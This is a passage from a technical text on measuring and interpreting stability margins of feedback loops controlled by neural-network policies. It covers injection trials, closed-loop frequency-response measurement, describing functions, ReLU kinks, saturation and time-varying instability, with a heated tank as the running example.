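In an unstable loop, the oscillation may also stop growing before it meets the rule for instability. With the gain 5 per cent above its limit at 60 °C, the tank's temperature swings should level off at roughly 4.5 °C, because the policy's curve flattens on either side of the operating point. A rule that required the temperature to leave a band of ±5 °C would classify this run as stable. A steady oscillation that starts from a small disturbance should therefore count as unstable, whatever the oscillation's size.

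Noise can make a stable loop look unstable, because a loop near its limit amplifies noise strongly and its temperature may leave the band. In a simulator, the engineer can run each case twice with the same random noise, once with the disturbance and once without, and apply the rule to the difference between the runs. On real equipment the noise is different every time, so the engineer has to repeat each trial several times.

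### Searching for the limit

The search for the gain margin works as it did on the linear model, except that a simulation replaces each eigenvalue calculation. At 60 °C the tank is stable with a gain of 2 and unstable with a gain of 4. Five more runs narrow that interval to a width of less than 0.1, which is about as much precision as 130-minute runs can support.

Bisecting on delay is riskier because a loop can become stable again at a longer delay, as Mirkin's example showed. The linear model's crossovers show whether this is possible. Each crossover produces a series of critical delays, spaced 2π/ω_c apart. At each critical delay, a pair of roots becomes unstable if |L| is falling with frequency at that crossover, or stable again if |L| is rising. The tank has a single crossover, where |L| is falling, so a longer delay cannot restore stability and bisection is safe.

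Loops often have several crossovers, and the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that these appear systematically in systems with pure time delays or several vibration modes. For such a loop, or one without a linear model, the upward scan that precedes bisection needs delay steps much shorter than the period of the fastest oscillation the loop might sustain. Clements scanned throughout, in steps of 0.2 dB for gain and 0.02 seconds for delay. At a crossover of 0.2 hertz, each delay step adds about 1.4° of phase lag.

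### An autopilot with gains set by a network

Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019), in *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, ran injection trials on a loop that contains a neural network. Their simulated aircraft must follow commands for sideways acceleration and is unstable without control. A network trained to move the fins directly learned poorly, so they kept a conventional autopilot with three feedback loops and trained a network to set its four gains. This network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and takes the angle of attack, altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) as inputs.

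Shin and colleagues considered the loop too nonlinear for classical analysis, so they went back to the physical meaning of the margins. They put a gain k in front of the actuator, found the value at which the loop became unstable, and reported 20 log₁₀ k as the gain margin. They then replaced the gain with a delay Δt, found its limit in the same way, and read the frequency f of the resulting oscillation from the time response. The phase margin in degrees is

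PM = 360 f Δt

A linear loop at its delay limit oscillates at its crossover frequency, so this is the earlier relation between phase margin and delay margin, expressed in degrees and hertz. For the tank at 60 °C, the critical delay is 2.7 minutes and the oscillation has a period of 16.2 minutes, so the phase margin is 360 × 2.7/16.2 = 60°, as before. The frequency must come from the delay trial, because the loop oscillates with a period of 7.4 minutes in the gain trial, which would give 131° instead.

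Shin and colleagues reported a gain margin above 6 dB and a phase margin above 45° at altitudes of 6, 8 and 10 km, and said other conditions gave similar results. The network kept adjusting the autopilot's gains during each run, so the trials included the effect of changing gains, which an analysis with fixed gains would omit.

The result is still hard to use as a measurement. Shin and colleagues gave no exact margins and no rule for calling a run unstable. The Mach number changed during the trials, so each result applies to a stretch of flight rather than an operating point. They searched only for an upper gain limit, although an aircraft that is unstable without control can also fail when the gain is too low. The training range extended to 14 km, well above the highest altitude in their results.

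### Margin trials on a pendulum

Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe carried out similar trials automatically in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*. They used a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a rod balanced upright at the arm's end. The controllers multiply each of two angles and two angular velocities by a fixed gain and add the results to get the motor voltage. These controllers are not neural networks, but the trial procedure would be the same for a network.

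To find a delay margin, Turchetta and colleagues reset the pendulum close to upright and ran the controller with its measurements delayed. They chose the delays by binary search, which needs about log₂ m steps for m possible delays. The search assumes that more delay always brings a stable loop closer to instability. For the gain margin, they scaled the controller's output. The resting voltage is zero, so scaling it does not move the operating point.

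Each run lasted 5 seconds and counted as stable if, throughout the last second, the arm stayed within 8° of its target and the pendulum within 4° of upright. A controller passed at a given delay or gain only if five independent runs were all stable. The researchers argued that slow divergence is rare in practice, but they still tested controllers with good margins in longer runs. They dropped some that had seemed stable but failed them.

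In the main experiment, they trained five controllers in simulation for each of three objectives: reward alone, reward with delay margin, and reward with lower gain margin. They ran each controller on the real pendulum five times in each of four conditions, so every entry in this table covers 25 runs. A run failed if the pendulum tilted by more than 20°.

| Condition on the real pendulum | Reward alone | With delay margin | With lower gain margin |
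|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% failed | 32% failed | 0% failed |
| Noise added to the motor voltage | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Noise added to the sensors | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 g added to the pendulum | 100% | 84% | 0% |

Margins estimated from short simulated runs clearly helped in choosing controllers that would work on the real machine. The percentages deserve less weight, because the 25 runs used only five controllers and so are not independent. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that the gain margin did better partly because its estimates were less noisy. The lower gain limit also matters a lot for a pendulum, which falls if the controller reacts too weakly.

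They also trained two controllers directly on the pendulum, one for reward alone and one for both reward and the lower gain margin. Neither failed with an extra 5 g. With an extra 9 g, the controller trained for reward alone failed in all five runs, while the other never failed. With 5 g and added noise, neither failed, but the controller trained for margin earned less reward.

Turchetta and colleagues do not formally bound the error of their estimates. Their experiments also do not show how well such estimates predict a neural network's behaviour on hardware, since Shin and colleagues tested a network only in simulation.

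### Measuring L with the loop closed

To measure L, the engineer adds a test signal d to the command at the break and records the command on both sides of it. Let v be the command that arrives from the policy and x = v + d the command that goes on to the heater, both as deviations from rest. The signal x travels around the loop and returns as v = −Lx. If D, V and X are the complex amplitudes of the three signals at one frequency, then

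L = −V/X and S = X/D

The symmetric disk margin follows directly. Since 1 + L = D/X and 1 − L = (X + V)/X, the earlier formula 2|1 + L|/|1 − L| becomes

α_max(ω) = 2|D|/|X + V|

Suppose the engineer injects a sine wave with an amplitude of 1 kW into the tank's heating command at 60 °C and 0.70 radians per minute. Using the rounded local gain, the command has an amplitude of 2.03 kW after the injection point and 1.15 kW before it. The sum of the two signals has an amplitude of 3.14 kW, so the margin at this frequency is 2/3.14 = 0.64, matching the value calculated from the model. The temperature moves by less than 0.6 °C in either direction.

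*Digital laser frequency control and phase stabilization loops* (2012) describes a simple measurement procedure that the team used on a laser measuring system intended for spacecraft. The tester applies a sine wave, waits for the start-up response to die away, records at least three periods, and uses a Fourier transform to find the amplitude and phase of each signal at the test frequency, then repeats the process at other frequencies. The measured loop responses agreed closely with the team's model.

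Testing one frequency at a time is slow for a process like the tank. Covering 0.1 to 2.0 radians per minute in steps of 0.1, with one period to settle and three to record at each frequency, would take about 15 hours. A multisine, a sum of sine waves, tests all 20 frequencies at once and takes a little over four hours. Each component must complete a whole number of cycles in the recording so that the Fourier transform can separate them cleanly.

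The disturbance's peak depends on the phases of its components. Twenty cosine waves of 0.2 kW that all peak together would reach 4 kW, but well-chosen phases keep the total near 1 kW. Grauer's *Efficient Methods for Aircraft Frequency Response Estimation at NASA* describes software that searches for phases that keep the peak low. The method also updates the Fourier transforms as each sample arrives, so engineers can watch the margins during a flight.

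### Noise and nonlinearity in the measurement

If the test signal is much weaker than the noise, the estimate of L moves towards −1 and the loop appears to have too little margin. In the extreme case of no injection, v and x are the same signal, so −V/X is exactly −1 and the loop appears to have no margin. The remedy is to average V/D and X/D over many periods before dividing the first by the second. Grauer notes that the variance of a frequency-response estimate falls with the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so doubling the test signal halves the typical error. Recording four times as many periods has about the same effect.

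If the test signal is too large, the policy's curvature affects the measurement. The engineer can check for this by repeating the measurement at half the amplitude. L should stay the same if the original signal was small enough. Changing the phases of a multisine is another check, because the phases affect the measured frequency response only if the loop is nonlinear. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) averages the response over multisines with different random phases. The flow oscillates by itself, so the test frequencies also have to avoid those already in the output.

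### From the measured response to the margins

Once L is known at enough frequencies, the engineer can find the gain, phase and delay margins by interpolation. The loop had to remain stable throughout the test, so the engineer does not need to prove separately that it is stable for small deviations. The test frequencies should be closest together around resonances, as in a calculated frequency grid.

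The peak of the measured |S| gives a lower bound on the phase margin. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) calculates this guaranteed phase margin as 2 arcsin(s_min/2), where s_min, the disk margin for σ = 1, is one divided by the peak. The paper uses a linear model, but the formula applies equally to a measurement. For the tank at 60 °C, s_min is 0.49 and the guaranteed phase margin is 28°, which is conservative compared with the classical phase margin of 60°.

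Delay has a similar bound. An extra delay τ changes a signal of frequency ω by at most a fraction ωτ of its size, so the loop remains stable if τ is less than one divided by the peak of ω|T|, where T = −V/D. For the tank at 60 °C, this guarantees stability for extra delays below 1.2 minutes, while the true delay margin is 2.7 minutes. *State-Compensation-Linearization-Based Stability Margin Analysis for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) also uses two measured peaks to calculate gain and time-delay margins for certain nonlinear systems. It measures a response by sweeping the frequency, then takes the peak of that response and the peak of the response multiplied by frequency.

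Some methods record only power spectra. Chiang (2005), in *In-flight control system stability margin assessment*, a patent application for spacecraft, estimates the sensitivity function S from the ratio of an output power spectrum to an input power spectrum. Power spectra contain no phase, so this ratio gives only |S|. This magnitude is enough to compute the disk margin with σ = 1 and the phase bound above, but not the symmetric disk margin.

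### Loops with several commands

If a policy outputs several commands, the engineer can inject a signal at one of them and leave the other loops closed. The formula L = −V/X then gives the loop transfer function for that command alone. Multi-loop disk margins require the full matrix L, which takes as many independent experiments to measure as there are commands.

One way to make the experiments independent is to change signs. For tests of a hovering octocopter, *System Identification of an Octocopter in Hover using Full-Harmonic Orthogonal Multisine Inputs* (2026) describes a two-input design with two manoeuvres. The first input receives the same multisine in both, while the second receives a multisine in one and its negative in the other. This lets both inputs use every frequency. The engineer puts the amplitudes of x from each experiment into the columns of a matrix X, does the same for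 V, and calculates

L = −VX⁻¹

at each frequency. Using the planned test signals in place of the measured X would be a mistake. Feedback changes the signals that actually reach the actuators, and the octocopter work notes that higher feedback gains generally distort them more.

### Testing on a live plant

Raising gain or delay until the loop oscillates should be done in a simulator, or on a rig like the pendulum where a failure does little harm. On a working plant, it is safer to measure L with a small test signal first and calculate the margins from that measurement.

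Even a small test signal can produce a large response if the margin is thin. At 90 °C, a 1 kW sine wave at 0.83 radians per minute would make the tank's heating command swing by about 19 kW and its temperature by 4.5 °C, according to the linear model. The engineer should therefore start with a very small amplitude and increase it only while the response stays within a preset limit. The injection should switch off automatically if the temperature leaves a safe band, and the operator needs a tested way to switch to a conventional controller.

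Grauer describes how such measurements were used in flight tests of NASA's X-56A, a remotely piloted research aircraft designed to flutter within its normal flight range. Engineers injected multisines into the roll, pitch and yaw commands and compared the measured response with the prediction as they extended the flight range towards flutter. On one flight with a classical control law, the roll response agreed closely with the prediction, and the engineers moved on quickly to the next conditions. On a later flight, the signal from the elevator loop was weak in roughly the top third of the frequencies, but the data still helped to verify the margins.

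Modest changes in gain or delay can be acceptable once a measurement has shown that the margins are large enough. Burken (1992) raised and lowered the feedback gain between roll rate and aileron command by 20 per cent to evaluate a method of extracting multi-loop margins from flight data. Grauer's *Aircraft Fault Detection Using Real-Time Frequency Response Estimation* describes flights of a small unmanned aircraft with extra delay in its command path. In the tank, a 20 per cent increase in gain would be safe at 60 °C but start an oscillation at 90 °C.

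The engineer can also use a planned gain change to check the measurement. Raising the gain at the break by 10 per cent should increase the magnitude of the measured L by 10 per cent at every frequency and leave its phase unchanged.

### When a trial disagrees with the linear margin

Linear predictions of gain limits can closely match nonlinear simulation, even for a complicated machine. With the rocket's adaptive control switched off, Clements found that the upper gain limits differed by at most 0.2 dB, a single search step. The lower limits differed by 0.8 to 2 dB, and the instabilities there were so slow and small that it was hard to tell exactly where they began.

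If a trial and the linear result differ, the frequency of the oscillation helps to find the cause. In a simple loop like the tank's, an error in the assumed gain changes the gain margin but not the oscillation frequency at that limit, while a delay missing from the model makes both lower than predicted. For the tank at 60 °C, the linear model with continuous control predicts a gain margin of 2.08 and an oscillation period of 7.4 minutes. A trial that gave a margin of 1.74 with the same period would suggest that the heater is 20 per cent stronger than in the model. A margin of 1.66 with a period of 9.2 minutes would match a controller that updates the heating only once a minute.

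A trial can also overestimate the margin, most often because the run was too short or the stability rule missed a small steady oscillation. A longer run just above the linear limit usually shows whether this has happened.

Linear and injected-signal results can also disagree because conditions change during a trial. During the rocket's boost phase, the phase margin changed considerably in the 10 to 20 seconds an instability took to appear, so the delay trials could not reproduce the linear value for a single moment. Clements could compensate in the gain trials by varying the inserted gain to follow the predicted margin, but could not do the same with a constant delay. Clements also found that the rocket's guidance system, which the linear analysis left out, reduced the low-frequency gain margin. Holding the guidance commands constant allowed a direct comparison with the linear analysis, but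 the lower margin applies in flight.

Controllers that adapt during operation need separate trials. The rocket's adaptive control can double or halve the loop gain, so the engineers expected it to add 6 dB to the upper gain margin. In the simulation, it added 3.0 to 4.8 dB with the engines' steering limits active and 3.6 to 6.0 dB without them. According to the NASA Engineering and Safety Center's *Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reduction Considerations*, launch vehicle teams typically use both linear analysis and nonlinear simulation.

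If the frequencies match, the runs are long enough and the conditions are constant, the remaining possible cause of the mismatch is the size of the disturbance. The engineer can reduce it until the measured limit stops changing. If that limit agrees with the linear margin, the margin and the original measurement are both correct, and the original measurement reflects how the policy behaves away from its operating point.

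## When signal size, kinks and saturation make a local margin misleading

A linear margin misleads when the policy's slope changes within the range of temperatures the loop reaches in service. A loop with a comfortable margin may start to oscillate after a large disturbance, while a loop that is unstable by the linear test may only hunt, oscillating steadily at a small amplitude.

### What a stable linearization proves

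Let x be the deviation of the loop's whole state from the operating point. The loop then follows

x′ = Ax + h(x)

where A is the closed loop's Jacobian and h(x) is everything the linear model leaves out. LibreTexts' *Lypanunov's Indirect Method* states the condition on h: its size divided by the size of x must approach zero as x does. If the linear model x′ = Ax is stable, the nonlinear loop then returns to the operating point from every sufficiently small disturbance.

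The usual proof, based on theory taught in Dahleh and Verghese's *Internal Stability for LTI Systems*, uses a quadratic function V = xᵀPx, with the matrix P chosen so that V falls along every solution of the linear model. The remainder h(x) adds 2xᵀPh(x) to the rate of change of V. Close to the operating point, this term is too small to stop V from falling, but further away it may not be.

How close to the equilibrium the state must start depends on h, which the linear analysis discards. For example, x′ = −x + x³/r² has the linearization x′ = −x at zero for every r, but x returns to zero only from starting values between −r and r. A loop with r = 0.001 would be useless in practice, but it has the same eigenvalue as one with r = 1,000.

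Margins computed by linearization also apply only to small enough disturbances. With a gain margin of 2.13, the loop still recovers from such disturbances when the gain increases by any factor below 2.13, but the disturbances may have to be much smaller than before the increase. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* reports that gain and delay margins worked well on its pendulum, which is only mildly nonlinear, and cautions that they may not fully describe robustness in general.

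### The effective gain for a sine wave

To account for signal size, engineers replace the slope with the describing function, the effective gain of a nonlinear element for a sine wave of a given amplitude. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sinusoidal-Input Describing Function (DF)*, a chapter of Gelb and Vander Velde's textbook *Multiple-Input Describing Functions and Nonlinear System Design*, covers the method. When a sine wave of amplitude A goes into the policy, the output has the same period but a different shape. To calculate the describing function, engineers keep only the part of the output at the input's frequency and divide it by A.

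Let g(e) be the reduction in heating when the temperature is e degrees above its resting value. If the policy has no memory and reacts equally to positive and negative errors, the describing function is

N(A) = (4/πA) ∫ g(A sin ψ) sin ψ dψ, with ψ running from 0 to π/2

For a trained network, a sum is easier. The engineer evaluates the policy g at n evenly spaced points ψₖ of a full cycle, sums g(A sin ψₖ) sin ψₖ, and multiplies the total by 2/(nA). The result is also the slope of the least-squares line fitted to the policy over the cycle.

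N(A) then takes the place of the local gain. The loop can sustain an oscillation of amplitude A and frequency ω if

1 + N(A)P(jω) = 0

For the tank, N(A) is a positive real number, so it adds no phase lag and the oscillation frequency is always 0.844 radians per minute, a period of 7.4 minutes. The largest stable loop gain is 8.50, and the process contributes a factor of 2, so the oscillation sustains itself when N(A) = 4.25. The same calculation gave the earlier estimate that the tank's swings would level off at 4.5 °C with the gain 5 per cent above its limit.

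### A policy that reacts more strongly to large errors

Suppose a different policy controls the tank at 60 °C. It changes the heating by 2 kW per °C while the temperature is within 1 °C of the target, and by 5 kW for each further degree. Its local gain is 2, so the linear analysis gives the same gain margin of 2.13 and delay margin of 2.7 minutes as before.

For swings larger than 1 °C, the describing function of this curve is

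N(A) = 5 − (6/π)[arcsin(1/A) + (1/A)√(1 − 1/A²)]

and the gain margin for a swing of amplitude A is 4.25/N(A):

| Temperature swing (amplitude) | Effective gain (kW per °C) | Estimated gain margin |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 °C | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| 1.5 °C | 2.66 | 1.60 |
| 2 °C | 3.17 | 1.34 |
| 3 °C | 3.75 | 1.13 |
| 5.1 °C | 4.25 | 1.00 |
| 10 °C | 4.62 | 0.92 |

A swing of less than about 5.1 °C dies out because its effective gain is below 4.25. A larger swing has a higher effective gain and grows. This threshold falls to 1.65 °C if the process gain rises by half, which is well within the linear margin, and to 1.1 °C if the process gain doubles. The estimated delay margin is also smaller for a swing of 2 °C, at 0.76 minutes instead of 2.7.

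The heater's limits eventually stop the growth. If the heating can rise or fall by at most 50 kW, the temperature settles into a steady swing estimated at about 13 °C. The loop therefore has two possible oscillations, but only the larger one persists, because any slight change in the smaller one's amplitude grows. *Steady-State Oscillations in Nonlinear Systems*, the next chapter of the same textbook, describes a relay-controlled loop in which, again, only the larger of two oscillations is stable.

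The engineer should therefore calculate the margin at several amplitudes, up to the largest swing expected in service. This calculation needs only the policy and the linear process model, so it is safer than injecting a large test signal into the running loop. At 0.844 radians per minute, an injection of up to about 2.4 kW would produce a steady temperature swing in this loop, but by the same estimate a slightly stronger one would start an oscillation that keeps growing.

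### The same slopes the other way round

If the policy responds with 5 kW per °C within 1 °C of the target and 2 kW for each further degree, the loop gain at the target is 10. This is above the limit of 8.50, so the linearized loop is unstable and has no margins.

The nonlinear loop behaves much better than this suggests. A small disturbance grows, but the effective gain falls as the swing gets larger, reaching 4.25 at an amplitude of about 1.6 °C. Larger swings shrink back to that amplitude, so the loop keeps oscillating there with a period of 7.4 minutes, while the heating moves about 6 kW either side of its resting value. Whether that is acceptable depends on the product in the tank and on the wear on the heater's valve or switchgear.

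KTH's lecture course *EL2620 Nonlinear Control* (2010) introduces describing functions with a controller whose limited output drives the process 4/(s(s + 1)²). For small signals, the loop gain is twice the stability limit, but the loop settles into a stable oscillation.

### How far to trust these estimates

The amplitudes above are estimates that assume the process removes most of the output's higher harmonics before the signal returns to the policy, which is known as the filter hypothesis. The tank passes the third harmonic, at three times the oscillation frequency, about a third as strongly as the main component. At the 5.1 °C edge, the third harmonic in the heating is about 6 per cent of the main component, so it contributes about 2 per cent of the temperature swing. In the hunting loop, it contributes about 3 per cent.

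An on-off policy is a harder test. Suppose the heating switches from 50 kW above its resting value to 50 kW below when the temperature rises past the target, and back again when it falls past it. The describing function is 4 × 50/(πA), which predicts an oscillation with an amplitude of 15.0 °C and a period of 7.4 minutes. This loop can also be solved exactly. After the temperature crosses the target, it keeps moving in the same direction for the 2 minutes of dead time, so it peaks at 100(1 − e^(−0.2)) = 18.1 °C from the target, and the period is 7.3 minutes. The predicted period is close, but the actual peak is about a fifth higher than predicted.

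*Analytical Justification for the Filter Hypothesis* explains that this kind of error arises because the method approximates the first harmonic of the true oscillation, not its waveform. The first harmonic of the exact solution has an amplitude of 14.8 °C, close to the predicted 15.0 °C. An engineer who needs the highest temperature should therefore allow for a higher value than the describing function gives.

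The describing-function method is least reliable when the process has a resonance above the oscillation frequency, because the resonance can amplify a harmonic that the calculation ignores. Researchers have also constructed loops that oscillate even though the method predicts no oscillation. It can help locate possible oscillations, but it can't prove that a loop is stable.

If the curve is asymmetric around the operating point, it adds a constant component to the output that shifts the average temperature, and the simple formula ignores this shift. If the policy has memory or several inputs, a single curve N(A) no longer describes it, and the engineer has to vary the frequency and the combination of inputs as well as the amplitude. LibreTexts' *Describing Function* notes that the method also gives no transient response. The 5.1 °C edge is the amplitude of an established oscillation, so the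 sudden disturbance needed to start one may be larger or smaller.

Running the nonlinear simulation from disturbances of different sizes, some predicted to fade and some to grow, addresses all of these problems. If the change from fading to growing happens near the predicted amplitude, the estimate is good enough to guide a design; otherwise, the simulation is the better evidence.

### Operating points on a kink

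The policy with slopes of 2 and 5 is exactly a small ReLU network. With R(z) for the larger of z and zero, and e for the temperature minus 60 °C, its heating is

u = 109.8 − 2R(e) + 2R(−e) − 3R(e − 1) + 3R(−e − 1)

If the heat load rises by 2.5 kW, the tank settles at 59 °C, where the curve has a kink. From there, each degree the tank cools adds 5 kW, and each degree it warms removes 2 kW. The operating point now has two Jacobians, one giving a gain margin of 2.13 and the other an unstable loop.

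Neither describes the loop at 59 °C. The linearization theorem doesn't apply there because the remainder h(x) is proportional to x on one side of the kink, so it doesn't shrink faster than x. For a sine wave centred on the kink, the effective gain is the average of the two slopes, 3.5, and the margin is 1.21. But the policy reacts more strongly to cold than to warmth, which raises the average temperature slightly into the region with the gentler slope. Accounting for this shift raises the estimated margin to about 1.4. This estimate is rougher than the earlier ones because the asymmetric output contains a second harmonic, which the process attenuates less than it would a third harmonic.

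Even two stable Jacobians would not settle the question in general, because a loop that alternates between two stable linear systems can still diverge.

Automatic differentiation does not flag kinks. The slope of a ReLU is undefined at the point where it switches, and common software sets it to zero there. At 59 °C the software would return a local gain of 2 and therefore the comfortable margin. The result is worse at 60 °C, where the true slope is −2 on both sides. R(e) and R(−e) both switch at e = 0, so the software returns a slope of zero and the calculated margin is infinite.

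Some designs guarantee that the operating point lies exactly on a kink. If a ReLU network has no constant terms and its inputs are errors, all its neurons switch at the operating point, where every error is zero.

To find kinks, the engineer uses finite differences to compute the slope separately on each side of the operating point. At 59 °C the two slopes are 5 and 2, while a central difference gives 3.5. For a network with several inputs, the distance to the point where a neuron switches is |p|/‖∇p‖, where p is the neuron's value before the ReLU and ∇p is its gradient with respect to the network's inputs, which are scaled so that one unit is a comparable change in each. The formula is exact if no other neuron switches first. Where many neurons switch close together, it is easier to compute the Jacobian at a few hundred random points nearby and calculate the margins for each. A wide spread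 in these margins means no single margin describes the loop there.

### Linear regions smaller than the noise

A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, and its slope is constant within each region. If the regions are smaller than the measurement noise, the slope keeps changing even when the process is at rest.

Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) counted the linear regions in trained policies in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks of 18 shapes, with 32 to 192 neurons, on four simulated walking and swimming tasks. They identified each input's region by its pattern of active and inactive neurons, recorded as 1s and 0s. They followed the straight lines between successive states of a run and calculated exactly where the pattern changed.

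The number of boundaries along a run was roughly proportional to the number of neurons and slightly higher for deeper networks. Training raised it by only about 50 per cent along the finished policy's path. Paths produced by random actions had a similar density of boundaries, so a trained policy's operating range is not noticeably smoother than the rest of its input space. Networks trained to imitate an expert's actions had a much lower density.

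Cohan and colleagues did not compare the size of the regions with sensor noise, but their results allow a rough estimate. A long straight line through the origin of the input space crossed about as many boundaries as the network has neurons. If a network has 128 neurons and most of the crossings lie within three standard deviations of the average input, the boundaries are about 0.05 standard deviations apart. One standard deviation is 15 °C in the tank's scaling, so the spacing is about 0.7 °C. Ordinary thermometer noise could move the reading back and forth across a boundary.

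A count of regions does not show how much the slope changes at each boundary. In a wide network, one neuron usually contributes only a small part of the slope, so crossing a boundary may change the margin very little. A network with a few strong neurons can have far fewer boundaries but a much larger slope change at each.

The check is to average the slope over the noise. The engineer adds random samples of realistic noise to the resting measurement, computes the slope at each sample and takes the mean. For the policy with a slope of 2 inside ±1 °C and 5 outside, normally distributed noise gives these results at the target:

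| Standard deviation of the noise | Average slope (kW per °C) | Gain margin |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| 0.5 °C | 2.14 | 1.99 |
| 1 °C | 2.95 | 1.44 |
| 2 °C | 3.85 | 1.10 |

The average describes the loop fairly well if the noise changes much faster than the loop can respond. Slow noise travels around the loop like any other disturbance, so the engineer has to simulate it.

Noise can also steady a loop. With the slopes reversed, noise with a standard deviation of 1 °C lowers the average slope from 5 to 4.05, just under the limit of 4.25, so the hunting should stop. A loop that is steady with a noisy sensor may therefore begin to hunt when someone fits a less noisy one. According to a later chapter of Gelb and Vander Velde's textbook, also on MIT OpenCourseWare, Oldenburger found experimentally how adding a small, fast signal affects a control system, and explained the effect,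 which he called signal stabilization.

### Saturated and on-off policies

Most policies limit their output with a final tanh or by clipping. At the limit the slope is nearly zero, so the loop is effectively open and its margins are huge, as at 120 °C. On a stable process these margins are correct for small disturbances, but they don't describe how the loop behaves when a disturbance is large enough to move the policy's output off the limit.

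Suppose a policy leaves the heating at its resting value while the temperature is within 2 °C of the target, and otherwise adds or removes 50 kW. Its slope at the target is zero and its margins are infinite. A disturbance of 1.9 °C fades by itself. A sudden disturbance of 2.5 °C makes the policy remove 50 kW, and because of the dead time it keeps doing so for 2 minutes after it should have stopped. The temperature falls to 16 °C below the target, and the loop then oscillates indefinitely at about that amplitude, with a period of 7.3 minutes. The describing function predicts the amplitude reasonably well, at 15 °C. It also predicts that no oscillation is possible if the policy acts only on errors of more than about 7.5 °C.

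Training can produce policies of this kind. The fastest way to move a linear process with a limited actuator is generally to run the actuator at one limit and then the other. Rewarding speed without penalizing effort therefore favours nearly on-off control.

The local gain of a nearly on-off policy depends almost entirely on where the engineer measures it. If the heating changes by −50 tanh(e/0.1) kW, the slope at the target is 500 kW per °C and the linearized loop is highly unstable. Half a degree away, the slope is 0.09 kW per °C and the gain margin is 47. Measuring the gain with a sine wave that crosses the switching point is much more useful than using either slope.

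Policies that choose from a list of fixed actions have zero slope everywhere except at the jumps. They have the describing function of a staircase, which Gelb and Vander Velde call a quantizer. If the tank's heating changes in steps of 2 kW for each °C, with the first step half a degree from the target, the effective gain approaches 2 kW/°C for large swings. It peaks at 2.55 kW/°C for a swing of about 0.7 °C, so the gain margin is 1.67, compared with 2.13 for a straight line with the same overall slope. Smaller steps with the same ratio of heating to temperature would have the same peak gain, but at a smaller swing.

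Saturation is most dangerous on a process that is unstable without control, because such a process needs a minimum amount of feedback. For example, with a local gain of 2 kW per °C, the version of the tank whose contents give off more heat as they warm up has a lower gain margin of 0.25 and an upper one of 1.81, which look adequate. If the heating can fall by at most 10 kW, the policy reaches that limit when the temperature is 5 °C too high. At 20 °C too high, the same 10 kW reduction amounts to only 0.5 kW per °C, which is a quarter of the local gain and therefore exactly at the lower gain margin. Beyond this point, the temperature runs away with the heater at its limit.

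The dead time tightens the limit because the temperature keeps rising for 2 minutes before the reduced heating has any effect, and a deviation grows by 22 per cent in that time. A sudden disturbance of more than about 16 °C is therefore too large. The linear margins would be the same even if the heating could fall by 100 kW.

A saturated operating point on this process is unstable from the start, even though the margins calculated from its crossovers would be infinite.

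For every operating point, the engineer should record how far each command is from its limits, and treat a huge margin where a command is close to a limit as a sign that the policy is barely acting. Logged data shows what fraction of the time the commands are at their limits. If the process is unstable without control, the engineer should also divide the largest available correction by the largest expected deviation, including its growth during the dead time. The loop cannot recover if that ratio is below the smallest gain that stabilizes the process, which is 0.5 kW per °C for this tank.

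## Why good margins at every operating point do not guarantee stability between them

A linear model at an operating point describes small motions around a steady condition, but setpoint changes and load swings take the process through conditions that are not steady, sometimes quickly. Suppose the tank rests at 60 °C and its heat load suddenly drops from 79.8 to 5.1 kW, the load at which it would rest at 90 °C. If the load acts through the same dead time as the heating, the thermometer reading climbs from 60 to 87 °C in the first 2 minutes after it starts to move, before any correction from the policy takes effect. It peaks near 101 °C about 2 minutes later. During this rise, the policy's local gain falls from 2 to 1 kW per °C, rises to 4 and drops to about 1.4 in little more than half of the loop's 7.4-minute oscillation period, so no single linearization on the grid describes the motion.

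The same problem occurs in gain scheduling, where a conventional controller changes its gains with the operating condition. A neural-network policy does much the same within a single function. Shamma and Athans, in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*, warn that the full scheduled loop may have none of the good properties of the local designs, not even stability.

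### Stable at every instant, but growing

The standard counterexample is a linear system x′ = A(t)x with two states and a matrix that changes with time:

A(t) = [−1 + 1.5 cos² t, 1 − 1.5 sin t cos t; −1 − 1.5 sin t cos t, −1 + 1.5 sin² t]

The semicolon separates the two rows. At every instant the eigenvalues are −0.25 ± 0.66j, so if the matrix stopped changing at any moment, every disturbance would die out. But *An efficient implementation of the Hill-Harmonic Balance method to obtain Floquet exponents* (2017) gives an exact solution that grows:

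x(t) = e^(t/2) (−cos t, sin t)

After 10 time units, this solution is 148 times its original size.

This happens because a stable linear system can amplify a disturbance for a while before reducing it. In this example, a state that points along (cos t, −sin t) grows at a rate of 0.5, while a state at right angles to it shrinks at a rate of 1. If the matrix is frozen, the state rotates out of the direction of growth and shrinks by more than it grew. When the matrix changes with time, the direction of growth rotates at the same speed as the state, so the state keeps growing.

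The same thing can happen in a feedback loop with good margins. *Gain Scheduling*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, shows an example that also comes from Shamma and Athans. The process is 1/(s² + 0.2s + 1 + 0.5θ), where θ lies between −1 and 1 and changes the resonance frequency. The controller adjusts to θ so that the loop transfer function is identical for every constant θ. Any grid of θ values, however fine, would therefore show the same good margins at every point. But the loop becomes unstable when θ varies as cos 2t.

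Stability depends on the frequency of that variation. The process resonates at about 1 radian per second and θ varies at 2, and varying a resonant system's stiffness at twice its natural frequency is the classic way to build up an oscillation. A load that swings near twice the resonant frequency can therefore be more dangerous than one that swings faster. In the two-state counterexample, replacing t in the matrix with Ωt makes the matrix change Ω times as fast, and the system is unstable only for Ω between 0.29 and 1.71.

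### How slowly the operating point has to move

Shamma and Athans give a condition that rules out this kind of instability. Suppose that, with the matrix frozen at any moment, a disturbance never exceeds m e^(−λt) times its initial size. The number m allows for temporary amplification, and λ is the decay rate. If the matrix never changes faster than

(λ − η)²/(4m ln m)

per unit of time, for some η between 0 and λ, disturbances in the time-varying system stay below m e^(−ηt) times their initial size. Any η above zero therefore guarantees decay. The condition limits only the speed of the changes, so the matrix may change a great deal overall.

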